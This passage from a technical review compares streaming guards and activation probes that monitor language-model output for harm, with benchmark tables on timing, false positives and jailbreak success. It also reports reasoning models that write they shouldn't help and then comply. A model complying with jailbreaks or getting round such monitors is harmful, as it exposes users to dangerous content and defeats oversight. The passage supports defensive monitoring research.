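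The guard needs far fewer labels than one per token. When Kavumba and colleagues labelled only about every eighth prefix, the guard still stopped 93.1% of unsafe responses on time, against 92.6% for the main version. A provider could therefore skip most of the sampling. Future-risk labels also carry over to other model families because they apply to stretches of text, which any guard can read, whereas boundary labels depend on how one model splits text into tokens.

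### What "on time" means

Kavumba and colleagues tested the guards on the 813 ordinary responses that Zhao and colleagues had annotated, all of them unsafe. An alarm is *on time* if it comes by the last token of the marked sentence, and *late* if it comes after that. If the guard never raises an alarm, the response counts as *missed*.

This definition is generous, since it would count an alarm at "garden" as on time even though the reader already has the whole secret by then. Kavumba and colleagues chose the end of the sentence because the annotations don't mark the first harmful word, and unsafe sentences usually start with neutral words. Their choice is reasonable given the data, but it means the on-time rate doesn't measure exposure.

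In 91% of the responses, the marked sentence is the first one. So the test rarely includes the difficult part of streaming moderation, a long harmless stretch that the guard must read without flagging before the harm begins. A guard that flagged every response at the first opportunity would get a perfect score. *SingProbe Technical Report* introduces a benchmark, SingStreamBench, that also checks whether a guard avoids flagging the harmless part of a response.

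The false positive rate has to be measured on other data, and Kavumba and colleagues used the harmless responses in XSTest-Resp, a set designed to cause errors in guards that react to alarming words. The last three rows of the table show 8-billion-parameter versions of StreamGuard that differ in how they turn the 16 harm scores into one target.

| Guard | On time | Late | Missed | Harmless responses stopped |
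|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B-strict | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, average score (main version) | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, worst score | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard, mildest score | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

The main version of StreamGuard does better than Qwen3Guard-Stream because it misses fewer harmful responses, about 40 of the 813 instead of 64, with almost the same rate of false positives. Each guard stopped about the same share of the responses it caught on time, 97.4% for StreamGuard and 97.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. If forecasting gave StreamGuard a head start of a few words, this test would be too coarse to show it.

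Besides their training targets, the two guards differ in their training data and base models, which are Llama 3 for StreamGuard and Qwen3 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. Kavumba and colleagues also built a small StreamGuard on a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, which allows a fairer comparison. It stopped 92.3% of harmful responses on time and missed 4.7%, against 88.3% and 9.6% for the Qwen3Guard-Stream of the same size. The false positive rates were again nearly equal, at 7.2% and 7.1%. The base model is therefore less likely to explain the difference, though the training data still might. The result is less favourable to StreamGuard in the middle of the size range, where its 3-billion-parameter version was on time slightly more often than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream (92.4% against 91.0%) but also stopped more harmless responses (6.0% against 4.9%).

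### The worst continuation and the mildest

The different versions of StreamGuard give better evidence about training targets, because they share a base model and training data. Suppose a prefix has a 0.05 chance of leading to a harmful continuation, and the judge scores each of 16 continuations as 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. The average score will be close to 0.05, but the worst score will be 1 if any continuation is harmful, which happens 56% of the time. A guard trained on the worst score therefore learns to treat many low-risk prefixes as dangerous. It stops more harmful responses on time (95.1%) than the main version does, but it also stops 1.5 times as many harmless ones.

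Taking the mildest score has the opposite effect. The target is high only if all 16 continuations are harmful, so the guard learns to wait until harm is nearly certain across the whole pool of models. Of the harmful responses it caught, it stopped only about 90% on time, and its late alarms rose from 2.5% to 9.0%. On this benchmark, waiting for near-certainty often meant stopping the response after the harmful sentence was over. The delay lowered the false positive rate only slightly, from the main version's 4.5% to 4.1%.

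Whether the worst-score version is worth its extra mistakes depends on how rare harmful responses are. If 10 of 1,000 responses are harmful, the worst-score version would stop 0.25 more harmful responses on time than the main version, but also 23 more harmless ones. That is about 90 harmless responses stopped for each additional timely stop. Ordinary traffic contains fewer alarming words than XSTest-Resp, so the ratio should be lower in practice, but harmful responses may also be rarer than 1 in 100, which would raise it.

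A provider might get the same effect just by lowering the threshold of the main version. Kavumba and colleagues report each version only at a threshold of 0.5, so their results don't show whether any of the targets gives a better trade-off or just a different point on the same curve. They also didn't train StreamGuard's base model on boundary labels or copied final labels, which would have compared the labelling schemes directly.

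### Using a forecast to cancel alarms

Unlike StreamGuard, which uses its forecast to raise alarms, *FreoStream* uses one to cancel them. Wang, Shen and their co-authors were concerned with guards that react to a sensitive word too soon, for example by stopping at "overdose" in a passage about preventing overdoses.

The system starts with an ordinary streaming guard, a Qwen3Guard-Stream with 0.6 billion parameters. When the guard flags a token, a second copy of the model, with a small set of additional weights, writes a short summary of how the response will probably continue. It then reasons about the text and the summary together and gives its own verdict. The system ends the response only if both verdicts are "unsafe". To create training data for the second copy, GPT-4o wrote summaries and reasoning for responses cut off at random points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared each summary with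 the real continuation, and the poor matches were discarded.

Separately, they trained the first guard further on signals from the reasoning data. A model trained on such data learns many things that a fast classifier doesn't need, such as how to write a summary. At each training step, they therefore kept only the part of the reasoning data's update that lay along the same line as the update from ordinary safety labels.

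The tests of the system used GPT-4o as the chatbot and GPT-5 to judge the outcomes. They covered four sets of sensitive but harmless prompts and four kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

| Version | Harmless requests refused | Successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Original guard | 28.4% | 17.2% |
| With the second opinion only | 7.1% | 17.1% |
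| With the additional training only | 28.7% | 12.0% |
| With both | 7.2% | 12.5% |

The second opinion removes about three quarters of the refusals, and the additional training removes more than a quarter of the successful jailbreaks. Because the second opinion runs only after the first guard flags something, it can cancel a flag but can't catch anything the first guard misses. The small rise from 12.0% to 12.5% is probably due to correct flags that it cancelled.

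The verifier's check also takes time. The chatbot keeps writing while the verifier runs, and the verifier may write up to 1,024 tokens of its own. The total running time was close to that of the original guard, but it doesn't measure how much harmful text appears between the first flag and the final verdict. If the provider shows words as they are generated, the reader sees everything the chatbot writes in that interval. The provider could prevent this by pausing the display whenever the first guard flags a response, so that only readers of flagged responses have to wait.

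### Reading the words the model didn't choose

A text guard receives only the token that the software picked at each step, not the probabilities of the other candidates. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives its guard those probabilities too. After the treasure-hunt bot has written "under", the guard could receive the information that "the" has a 40% probability of being the next word, before the software has chosen one.

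Different models use different sets of tokens, so the guard needs a common format. Huang and colleagues take the 50 most likely candidates at each step, look up each one's embedding in the guard's own vocabulary, and average them by probability:

$$z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} \bar p_{i,j}\, e_{i,j}$$

Here $e_{i,j}$ is the embedding of candidate $j$ at step $i$, and $\bar p_{i,j}$ is its probability, rescaled so that the 50 probabilities add up to 1. The guard reads the prompt and one such average for each step. This puts it between a text guard and a probe, because it needs the running model's probabilities but not its activations.

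The training target is again future risk, estimated from 16 continuations. Unlike Kavumba and colleagues, Huang and colleagues draw the continuations from the same model that wrote the prefix, so the target describes that model's commitment instead of an average across a pool of models. To check that 16 was enough, they compared the estimates with ones based on 128 continuations. The typical difference was 0.07, and 3.6% of prefixes would have switched between safe and unsafe.

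They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted and the estimated risk. After the first ten tokens of Qwen3-8B's responses to one set of prompts, their guard scored 0.014, Qwen3Guard-Stream 0.115 and the Streaming Content Monitor 0.175. The square roots of these scores give typical errors of 0.12, 0.34 and 0.42. However, the two older guards weren't trained to estimate future risk. Qwen3Guard-Stream is supposed to give a low score to a prefix that is still harmless, even if the response is likely to become harmful, and this test counts that low score as an error. StreamGuard, which was trained to forecast, wasn't among the 13 methods compared.

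A control experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that the training target matters much more than the probabilities. They trained the same guard on the chosen tokens alone, and it scored 0.016 on the same test. A guard that reads only text thus achieved about 98% of the improvement over Qwen3Guard-Stream. The probabilities helped somewhat more when the guard monitored Llama 3 8B, where it scored 0.023 with them and 0.029 without. This fits the theoretical result that a model's internal numbers add nothing to the full text for a guard with enough computing power, and 8 billion parameters were nearly enough here.

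The guard also did well against jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues used six attack methods on Qwen3-8B and let the guard decide after ten tokens. Without a guard, about 54% of the attacks succeeded on one set of harmful requests and 38% on another. With the 8-billion-parameter guard, no method succeeded more than 1% of the time. Ten tokens are usually enough to tell whether a model is refusing or complying, and when every request is harmful, complying is nearly the same as giving a harmful answer. The test contained no harmless requests, so it doesn't measure how many ordinary answers the guard would cut off at the tenth token.

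## Diagnostic tests: what early alarms respond to

When a guard stops an answer at its tenth token, it may have detected where the answer is heading, or it may only have reacted to a suspicious prompt. Ordinary benchmark scores can't distinguish these cases, because most harmful answers in benchmarks follow harmful prompts. Several groups have therefore built tests that keep the prompt fixed or hide it.

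### One prompt, two answers

Lenin and colleagues tested their guard, HaloGuard 2.0, on 332 matched pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, but one turns harmful partway through and the other stays harmless. In the treasure hunt, a visitor might ask "Is the prize hard to find?" One answer says the prize is under the third bench, and the other says it is under lock and key. The guard handles the pair correctly only if it stops the leak and lets the harmless answer finish. A guard that judged by the prompt alone would treat both answers alike and fail every pair.

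The table shows the results for the base guard, an early version with conventional training data.

| The base guard raised an alarm on | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| the harmful response only (correct) | 46 | 13.9% |
| both responses | 152 | 45.8% |
| neither response | 134 | 40.4% |
| the safe response only | 0 | 0% |

Tossing a coin for each response would get 25% of the pairs right. The guard stopped the harmful response in 198 pairs, and in 152 of those it also stopped the safe twin. Its first alarm on the harmful responses came a median of 40 tokens before the onset, which would look like successful prediction in a test with only harmful responses.

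The guard gave both twins the same verdict 86% of the time, which is better evidence that it judged the prompt than the zero in the last row. Lenin and colleagues draw that conclusion from the zero, arguing that a guard that read the responses would sometimes get a pair backwards. That inference is weak, since a perfect guard would never get a pair backwards either. If anything, 46 correct pairs and no reversals suggest that the guard took in something from the responses.

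Even that doesn't prove the prompt was responsible, because twins can also share vocabulary. Two measurements on a later, intermediate version point more directly to the prompt. That version raised 37.4% of its false alarms within the first three tokens of the response. At the first token, it had processed the whole prompt and at most one word of the answer. Its score at that point was 0.59 on safe responses it later flagged and 0.24 on those it didn't.

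A guard needs to see the prompt, because "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmless after a question about soup and alarming after one about explosives. But it goes wrong when it forms a verdict from the prompt and doesn't revise it as the answer unfolds. The prompt can also bias verdicts on finished responses. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, compares verdicts on responses with and without the prompt. Harmful prompts made the best-performing guard more likely to flag a response regardless of its content, while safe prompts had little effect.

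### Where the shortcut comes from

Of the 144,721 unsafe responses in the base guard's training set, only 3,122 (2.2%) had any safe text before the harm. Lenin and colleagues used models with weakened safety training to generate harmful answers, and such models tend to start complying at once.

In the other 97.8%, every token is labeled "unsafe", including the first. The guard has to predict that first label almost entirely from the prompt. Very few training examples have a correct score that starts low and rises later, so training does little to teach the guard to keep checking for a change.

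A guard that relied on the prompt alone would flag many safe responses. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), seven open models answered the same 6,000 prompts. Slightly more than half of the prompts were labeled malicious, but at least 93% of the responses to those prompts were safe. Only 509 prompts drew a harmful response from any model, and only 18 drew one from all seven. These figures somewhat exaggerate the gap between harmful prompts and harmful responses, because many of the "malicious" labels mark attempts to override a model's instructions, not requests for dangerous content.

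Mishra and colleagues then trained five classifiers on full responses and tested them with the response hidden. Four of them reached an F1 of 0.53 to 0.54 on harmful responses, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 when they could read the response. The prompt therefore provides much of the signal, but more than half of the responses these four classifiers blocked without reading them were safe. For four of the five classifiers, most of the improvement in ranking harmful responses above safe ones came within the first 10% of the response. The opening words therefore add information, but the labels record whether the model complied with a malicious request, and an opening refusal usually shows that it did not.

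### Teaching a guard to read the answer

To correct the base guard, Lenin and colleagues collected its mistakes and generated 106,043 new responses based on them. Every safe response is paired with an unsafe one that has the same prompt and similar length and vocabulary. In 51.2% of the unsafe responses, the harm follows a safe opening such as a caveat, a refusal or an overview. The software generates the opening and the harmful continuation separately, so the point where the harm begins is known exactly. Training gives triple weight to tokens within 16 places of that point.

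The unsafe twins were essential. In an earlier attempt, Lenin and colleagues relabeled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding harmful counterparts. This halved the false positive rate but lowered recall by 17 points, because the guard began classifying whole topics as safe.

Lenin and colleagues trained a copy of the base guard on the new responses, then released a model whose weights are the average of the two. Across six benchmarks, average F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false positives fell from 1,465 to 912. The gain may be smaller on a new provider's traffic because some of the mistakes used to build the corrective data came from those same benchmarks, although the team screened out copies and near-copies of the test items.

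The F1 gain doesn't prove that the guard now reads the answer. The only matched-pair score Lenin and colleagues report after correction is 88%, up from 13.9%. It comes from an early version of the corrective data in which different models wrote the safe and unsafe twins, so a guard could tell them apart by writing style. The guard probably did this to some extent, since that version of the data improved benchmark F1 by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues then used one model to write both twins, but they give no matched-pair score for the released guard.

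A drop in the false positive rate is indirect evidence of improvement. The rate fell from 14.1% to 5.4% on XSTest-Resp and from 14.1% to 4.9% on WildGuardTest, two sets with many safe answers to harmful-sounding prompts. But on WildGuardTest, the released guard missed 30.1% of the harmful responses, slightly more than the base guard's 28.7%.

Averaging the weights also reduced the model's ability to catch late harm. In an earlier round of the same work, recall at the onset was 72.6% for the corrected copy alone and 47.6% for the equal average. But the corrected copy had a lower benchmark F1, 76.3 against 81.0, so choosing by benchmark score favored the model that was worse at catching harm mid-response. Lenin and colleagues suggest that a provider who cares most about early detection may prefer a model closer to the corrected copy.

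### An audit of two guards that fire early

In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared when guards raised an alarm with where annotators saw the harm begin. They picked 300 responses in which the unsafe passage was easy to locate, had annotators mark the explicitly risky tokens, and took the first marked token as the onset. They recorded where each guard first raised an alarm as a fraction of the response's length.

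Two guards trained on token labels, Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor, tended to fire before the onset. Fang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on isolated keywords. In some of their examples, Qwen3Guard-Stream fired wrongly even when it received only the response, so the prompt can't have caused those errors.

The third system in the audit was their own. NExT-Guard starts from a guard built for finished responses and reads that guard's activations with a sparse autoencoder. Like the transcoder in the "rabbit" experiment, this network re-expresses the activations as a list of features. It learns by trying to rebuild the original activations from that list. (NExT-Guard is still a text guard, because the activations are the guard's own.)

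To find the features that matter, Fang and colleagues run the guard on responses labeled safe or unsafe as a whole. They take each feature's highest value in each response and compute

$$s_j = \frac{\mu_j^{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_j^{\text{safe}}}{\sigma_j^{\text{unsafe}} + \sigma_j^{\text{safe}}}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of those peaks for feature $j$ and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. If a feature peaks at 3 on average in unsafe responses and 1 in safe ones, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.5, its score is 1. They typically keep the 32 features with the highest scores. During generation, the risk at token $t$ is the weighted sum of the current values $v_j(t)$ of the selected features:

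$$c_t = \sum_{j} s_j\, v_j(t)$$

The system stops the response when $c_t$ passes a threshold. The method needs no token labels, but it needs labels for whole responses and a trained autoencoder, although Fang and colleagues call it training-free.

NExT-Guard averaged an F1 of 84.3 on three response benchmarks, compared with 77.0 for the next-best streaming guard. The entire lead comes from one benchmark, SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8 and the best streaming competitor scored 63.7. On BeaverTails it scored lower, at 81.2 against 84.6.

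In the timing audit, the distribution of NExT-Guard's alarms closely followed the distribution of human-marked onsets. This doesn't show that the alarms were well timed on individual responses, because two distributions can match even if the guard is early on half the responses and late on the other half. The audit also used responses in which the harm was easy to locate, which favors a method that looks for features that peak on particular words.

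Different labels may partly explain why the alarms come early. Under its word-by-word labels, the Streaming Content Monitor should fire at "prize", while the annotators in this audit would probably have marked "bench". This doesn't explain Qwen3Guard-Stream's early alarms, since its boundary labels also start at "bench".

### Premature interruption or useful forecast?

Fang and colleagues treat an alarm before the onset as a mistake. Kavumba and colleagues train their guard to predict future risk, so for them early alarms are the purpose of the system. The audit can't show which view is right, because all 300 responses turned harmful and every early alarm was therefore correct in hindsight.

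To illustrate the difficulty, we can compare the earlier treasure hunt reply, with its invented future risks, to a harmless reply that is identical up to "The prize is under" but continues with "lock and key". Suppose the visitor's question was suspicious enough to trigger a guard that reacts to prompts.

| What the guard responds to | Stops the leak at | Stops the harmless twin at | Future risk at that point |
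|---|---|---|---|
| A suspicious prompt | the first word | the first word | 0.30 |
| Alarming words | "prize" | "prize" | 0.25 |
| Future risk of at least 0.1 | the first word | the first word | 0.30 |
| Future risk of at least 0.9 | "third" | never | 0.98 |
| Visible harm | "bench" | never | 1.00 |

The prompt reader and the cautious forecaster behave identically here, and both fail the matched-pair test. Yet the forecaster's alarm is justified if a leak is bad enough to warrant stopping at a risk of 0.1. The test therefore measures whether a guard's verdict depends on the answer, not whether an early alarm was reasonable.

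To test whether an early alarm predicted a leak, one can cut the response off where the alarm came and have the same model continue it many times. The alarm was a useful forecast if 98 of 100 continuations leak the secret, and premature if only 2 do. For rates in between, whether the alarm was useful depends on how harmful a leak is compared with a wrong stop.

Comparing the guard's scores with the measured risk at many points in the same reply would also tell apart the two guards that look alike. As the risk rises from 0.20 at "historian" to 0.98 at "third", the forecaster's score should rise too, while the prompt reader's score should stay about the same.

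### Benchmarks in which the harm comes first

Kavumba and colleagues' timing results also don't establish what early alarms respond to. All 813 responses in their test are unsafe, and the marked sentence comes first in 91% of them, so only about 73 responses test whether a guard handles harm that appears later.

The bias goes beyond this one test set. *SingProbe Technical Report* notes that most unsafe responses in existing safety datasets turn harmful near the start. To counter this, its SingStreamBench benchmark mixes six kinds of sample, including:

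- harmful prompts that receive a refusal
- safe openings that continue safely
- unsafe responses with background information or a disclaimer placed in front
- prompts that combine harmless questions with a harmful one, so that safe answers come before the unsafe one

The core version has 210 manually checked samples and the full version 2,428. A language model judged each response sentence by sentence, along with the text before it, to find the sentence where the response becomes unsafe.

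On this benchmark, existing guards are much worse at locating the harm. Token-level AUC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe token gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. The strict 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream scored 0.955 on FineHarm but 0.868 on SingStreamBench and 0.845 on the full version. Its score for telling whole unsafe responses from safe ones fell less, from 0.993 to 0.962 and 0.937.

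Some of the drop may come from labeling. FineHarm marks individual words, while SingStreamBench treats everything from the start of the first unsafe sentence as unsafe, including neutral words. Ant Group also built SingStreamBench alongside its own competing product. Where one model wrote the disclaimer and another wrote the harmful answer, guards may also use the change in style to detect the onset. A similar change gave away Lenin and colleagues' early twins.

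### A test that would separate the explanations

A better test would use one model to produce both members of each pair. For example, a tester could stop the treasure-hunt bot after "historian", where the future risk is 0.20, and sample 100 continuations. About 20 would name the bench, and the rest would be harmless. Any leak and any harmless reply would then come from the same model and share the prompt and the first eighteen words, so a guard could tell them apart only by reading what comes next. During the shared opening, the tester should compare the guard's score with the measured risk.

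Mishra and colleagues' dataset nearly provides natural pairs, since some models gave harmful responses and others gave safe ones to about 490 of the same prompts. But those responses come from different models and open differently, so a guard could again learn which models' styles tend to go with harm.

The harm should also begin at different points in the output, for example after 20, 200 and 2,000 tokens. If it always began early, a guard that was reacting to the prompt could still appear to flag it on time. The later cases would show whether the guard raises no alarm during a long harmless stretch and still reacts when the text turns harmful.

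Commitment has to be measured separately from the guard's score. The log-odds method needs two fixed answers, so a test on harmful passages would have to use many continuations from the model that wrote the response. If all 8 continuations are harmful, the true probability of a harmful continuation could still be as low as 69% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 16 the bound is 83%, and with 100 it is 97%. A judge that was not used to train any of the guards should score the results, or the test would favor whichever guard had learned that judge's tendencies.

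Every guard should then process the same stored responses. *AERIC* (2026) describes this kind of replay, which records when each guard would first have fired on identical text, so that luck in sampling doesn't favor one of them. Two controls would show what the guards rely on. One gives the guard only the prompt, as Mishra and colleagues did, and the other gives it only the answer, as in *SEA-SafeguardBench*. The guards should also run at equal false positive rates on the harmless twins, since a lower threshold makes any guard fire earlier.

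The main obstacle is the amount of computation. With 200 prompts, two responses per prompt, 20 checkpoints per response and 100 continuations per checkpoint, the model would have to generate 800,000 continuations. Researchers could avoid much of this by sampling a few continuations at every checkpoint and adding more only where the risk seems to change.

*SingProbe Technical Report* describes a small experiment with part of this design. Its developers selected 16 combinations of a prompt and a safe opening for which three to five of eight sampled continuations were unsafe. From each combination they generated 24 different 64-token passages, then sampled eight continuations of every passage and had a separate guard judge all 3,072. This method holds the prompt and opening fixed and measures risk independently of the score under test. However, the experiment tested only a probe, not a text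 guard, and didn't systematically vary the depth of the harm. The risk estimates were also unstable. For each combination, 38% to 63% of the first eight continuations were unsafe, but about 76% of all the later ones were, perhaps because requiring 24 different passages changed the mix.

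## Tests of probes that read the model's internal state

A text guard that receives everything the model receives has as much information as a probe, but the probe can reuse computation the model has already done. Researchers have tested whether this makes the probe's alarms earlier or more accurate by training probes on activations taken after the model has processed the prompt, while it reasons, and while it writes the answer.

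### From activations to an alarm

The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of the activations at one layer:

$$s_t = w \cdot h_t + b$$

Here $h_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$ (4,096 numbers per layer in Llama-3.1-8B). Training on labeled examples sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The formula $1/(1+e^{-s_t})$ turns the score $s_t$ into an estimated probability of harm, so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 3 means 95%.

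Scores for single tokens are noisy, so developers pool them over time. Suppose a probe scores each word of the treasure-hunt reply −1 before "bench" and 3 from "bench" on. The system raises an alarm when the pooled score is above 0.

| Pooling method | At "historian" | At "bench" | At "garden" | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all words so far | −1.00 | −0.84 | −0.31 | never |
| Highest score so far | −1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | at "bench" |
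| Moving average, newest word has half the weight | −1.00 | 1.00 | 2.88 | at "bench" |
| Average of the latest ten words | −1.00 | −0.60 | 1.00 | two words after "bench" |

The average of the whole reply never raises an alarm, because 24 harmless words outweigh five harmful ones. The highest score and the moving average raise one immediately, but they would also do so if the probe had wrongly given "prize" a 3. The ten-word average would not raise an alarm over that one mistake, but it would detect the real leak two words late. Some probes also learn the pooling. An attention probe computes each token's weight from the activations, and other designs carry a small memory from token to token.

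### Before the first word of the answer

A probe can read the activations at the last prompt token before the model writes anything. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) describes probes that use only the input's activations to predict whether the model will refuse, fall for a jailbreak, ignore formatting instructions or give a low-confidence answer. The probes' warnings had high precision, and the probes also worked on test sets unlike their training data, but the behavior of longer outputs was harder to predict.

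Some probes at this point classify the prompt without trying to predict the answer. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a small neural network on Llama-3.1-8B's activations to classify prompts as harmful or benign. It reached an F1 of 83.5% on AEGIS 2.0, a public safety dataset, compared with a published 81.9% for WildGuard, a text guard with over 500 times as many parameters. It reached 99.1% on another dataset, but Khatri and colleagues left out that dataset's adversarial prompts. The probe takes little compute, but like any prompt check, it would let through the friendly question that leads to the treasure-hunt leak.

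In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) compared probe readings taken this early with a simpler signal, the model's confidence, as ways to detect hallucinations, in which a model makes up an answer. They asked seven models 500 trivia questions and trained linear probes to predict which answers would be wrong. The probes read the activations before the first token of the answer and at each of the next four positions. Confidence was computed from the probabilities the model had assigned to the tokens it wrote.

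Confidence predicted wrong answers better than the probe did in five of the seven models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC (the chance that a wrong answer ranks as more suspect than a right one) was 0.752 for confidence and 0.671 for the probe. The probe did slightly better only in the two smallest models. The comparison favored the probes, since Roy and colleagues used each model's best layer and position.

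The probe's remaining advantage was that it could be used before the model began to write its answer, when confidence in that answer isn't yet available. Before the first token, the probe's AUC was 0.630 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.663 in Pythia-1.4B (0.5 is chance). This signal is weak and may partly reflect how hard the question is.

Roy and colleagues also tested whether the signal causes the wrong answers. They changed the activations along the direction the probe had found, at six strengths, and let the model answer again. This corrected none of the wrong answers in any of the seven models. They intervened at only one layer and one position, so a broader intervention might have worked. A signal can still help a provider decide when to stop a response even if it doesn't cause the output. But a provider that wants to steer the model away from harm instead can't assume that a good probe shows how.

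These results don't carry over directly to harmful text, since a model can generate dangerous instructions with complete confidence. But they show why a probe should have to beat the available alternative that takes the least compute, and few of the safety studies test whether it does.

### While the model reasons

When a model reasons before answering, a probe has more activations to read before the answer is written. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested whether activations from the reasoning predict the answer's safety better than the reasoning's text does. They used five open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Such models often comply with harmful requests because further training on mathematics and science tends to weaken their refusals.

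The models answered harmful prompts from three benchmarks. Chan and colleagues cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and had it answer from that point. Each benchmark's own classifier then labeled the answer safe or unsafe. The probe predicted this label from the last layer's activations at each sentence's final token, compressed to 50 numbers.

The text-based monitors included GPT-4.1, two other OpenAI models, and ModernBERT, a small classifier that Chan and colleagues trained for the task. They also ran the benchmarks' classifiers on the reasoning itself and predicted a harmful answer whenever the classifiers flagged it as harmful. The table shows F1 scores for detecting safe answers, which were the minority, for s1.1-7B with up to 500 tokens of reasoning.

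| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at the base rate | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| ModernBERT | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Benchmark's classifier on the whole reasoning | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| Linear probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

Seven graduate students did no better than the software. They judged a smaller set of 60 cases, and a probe trained on only 100 examples outscored them. The students who had studied those 100 examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

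The text can be misleading because a model may write that a request is illegal and that it shouldn't help, then help anyway. A classifier that looks for harmful reasoning will get such cases wrong. This is a weakness of that kind of classifier, and the text may still contain the signal. None of the text monitors was a large model trained on the same labels as the probe, which would have been the closest match.

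The probe's lead also depends on the measure. F1 requires a threshold, and the benchmark classifiers used thresholds from a different task. PR-AUC removes that disadvantage because it summarizes precision and recall across all thresholds. By this measure, the probe still led clearly for s1.1-7B and s1.1-32B, but for R1-Distill-Llama-8B it scored 54.2 and the best text classifier scored 61.1. The two were about level for s1.1-14B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

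The probe's accuracy rose steadily as it read more of the reasoning. On StrongReject, its F1 rose from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end, whether the model had a budget of 500 or 4,000 tokens. Chan and colleagues conclude that a reliable prediction requires about half of the reasoning. Guessing scored 27 on this benchmark with the shorter budget, so the probe achieved nearly half of its final improvement over guessing from the prompt alone.

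Predicting a fixed distance ahead was harder. Probes given 30 to 40 sentences scored between 50 and 60 when predicting the model's answer 50 sentences later. With five sentences or fewer, scores for distant predictions fell to between 35 and 40. Probes trained only on complete reasoning predicted later answers better than probes trained specifically to do so, which suggests that the outcome at one point often stays the same at later ones.

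This fits Ri and colleagues' finding that the decision to refuse or comply is mostly settled after the first fifth of the reasoning. If the same holds for these models, the outcome is settled well before a linear probe can reliably detect it. The probe's warning would still come in time if the product hides the reasoning, but an alarm halfway through may come too late if the product displays it. For example, the treasure-hunt bot could reveal the secret by reasoning that it must not mention the third bench.

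Every prompt in these tests was harmful, so the scores don't show how often the probe would stop an ordinary conversation.

### Training a probe on the answer itself

Probes that monitor the answer face the same labeling problem as text guards, since most datasets label only finished responses. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the missing labels with an assumption about how harmful responses develop. Its training rule labels the first ten tokens of every response harmless and gives the last ten the label of the whole response. The tokens in between have no label, but the rule penalizes large changes in the score from one token to the next and any fall in the estimated risk.

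In the treasure-hunt reply, the words from "The hunt" to "Teams" would count as harmless and the words from "prize" to "garden" as unsafe. The rule doesn't specify where the score should rise in the nine words between. If the score never falls, the sum of its changes is the same wherever the rise happens, so the penalty for changes doesn't determine its position. The probe has to learn that position by comparing many responses.

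The assumption suits replies with a harmless opening but is wrong for those that start with the dangerous instruction, which are common in safety datasets. It also trains the probe to give a low score at the start, where a forecast would be most valuable, even if the model is already committed to the harm.

Kelp attaches to a frozen model, which means that training leaves the model itself unchanged. It compresses the activations at each token and uses them to update a memory of the response so far. A learned gate $z$, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old memory $s_{t-1}$ gives way to the new evidence $\hat s_t$:

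$$s'_t = (1-z)\, s_{t-1} + z\, \hat s_t$$

Kelp then extends the latest change slightly in the same direction, so the score responds sooner to rising risk. All of this adds 20 million parameters to a model that already has billions of them.

To test it, Li, Wu and colleagues had ten open models answer prompts from four safety benchmarks, so each model's probe could be trained and tested on that model's own responses, which is rare in this literature. They report two F1 scores. One uses only the verdict at the last token. The other, streaming F1, counts a response as flagged if any token triggers an alarm, as in a real product. The table shows how the memory and the training rule contributed for Qwen3-8B on WildGuard prompts.

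| Version | F1 at the last token | Streaming F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple probe on the latest token | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| With the memory | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| With the training rule | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| With both | 0.85 | 0.83 |

With the memory alone, the probe classified finished responses well but was unreliable partway through them, because its training had not constrained the earlier scores. The training rule fixed this only when combined with the memory. On its own, the rule lowered the streaming score on this benchmark, although it raised the score on the other three.

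When the system replaced every flagged response with a refusal, the share of harmful responses fell from 16.5% to 2.0%, and a general test of helpfulness barely changed. These results don't show that Kelp's alarms are early. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ADTGuard* that streaming F1 scores an alarm the same whether it comes at the first harmful word or the last.

A simpler design would read only the first few tokens of the answer. Mitra (2026) proposed such a probe in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, but added a notice in November 2026 stating that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported.

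### Combining layers

The layers of a model carry different information, and the most useful layer may change from token to token. ADTGuard therefore selects four layers at each token. It combines their activations in order of depth and uses the result to update a memory that it keeps throughout the response. In one training run with Qwen3-8B Base, which has 36 layers, almost three quarters of its selections were layers 20 to 22.

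ADTGuard also starts from labels for whole responses, but it doesn't assume in advance that the opening is harmless. In the first round of training, every token of a harmful response gets the label 1. In later rounds, Wei and colleagues mix that label with the probe's own earlier scores:

$$q_t = \beta + (1-\beta)\, c_t$$

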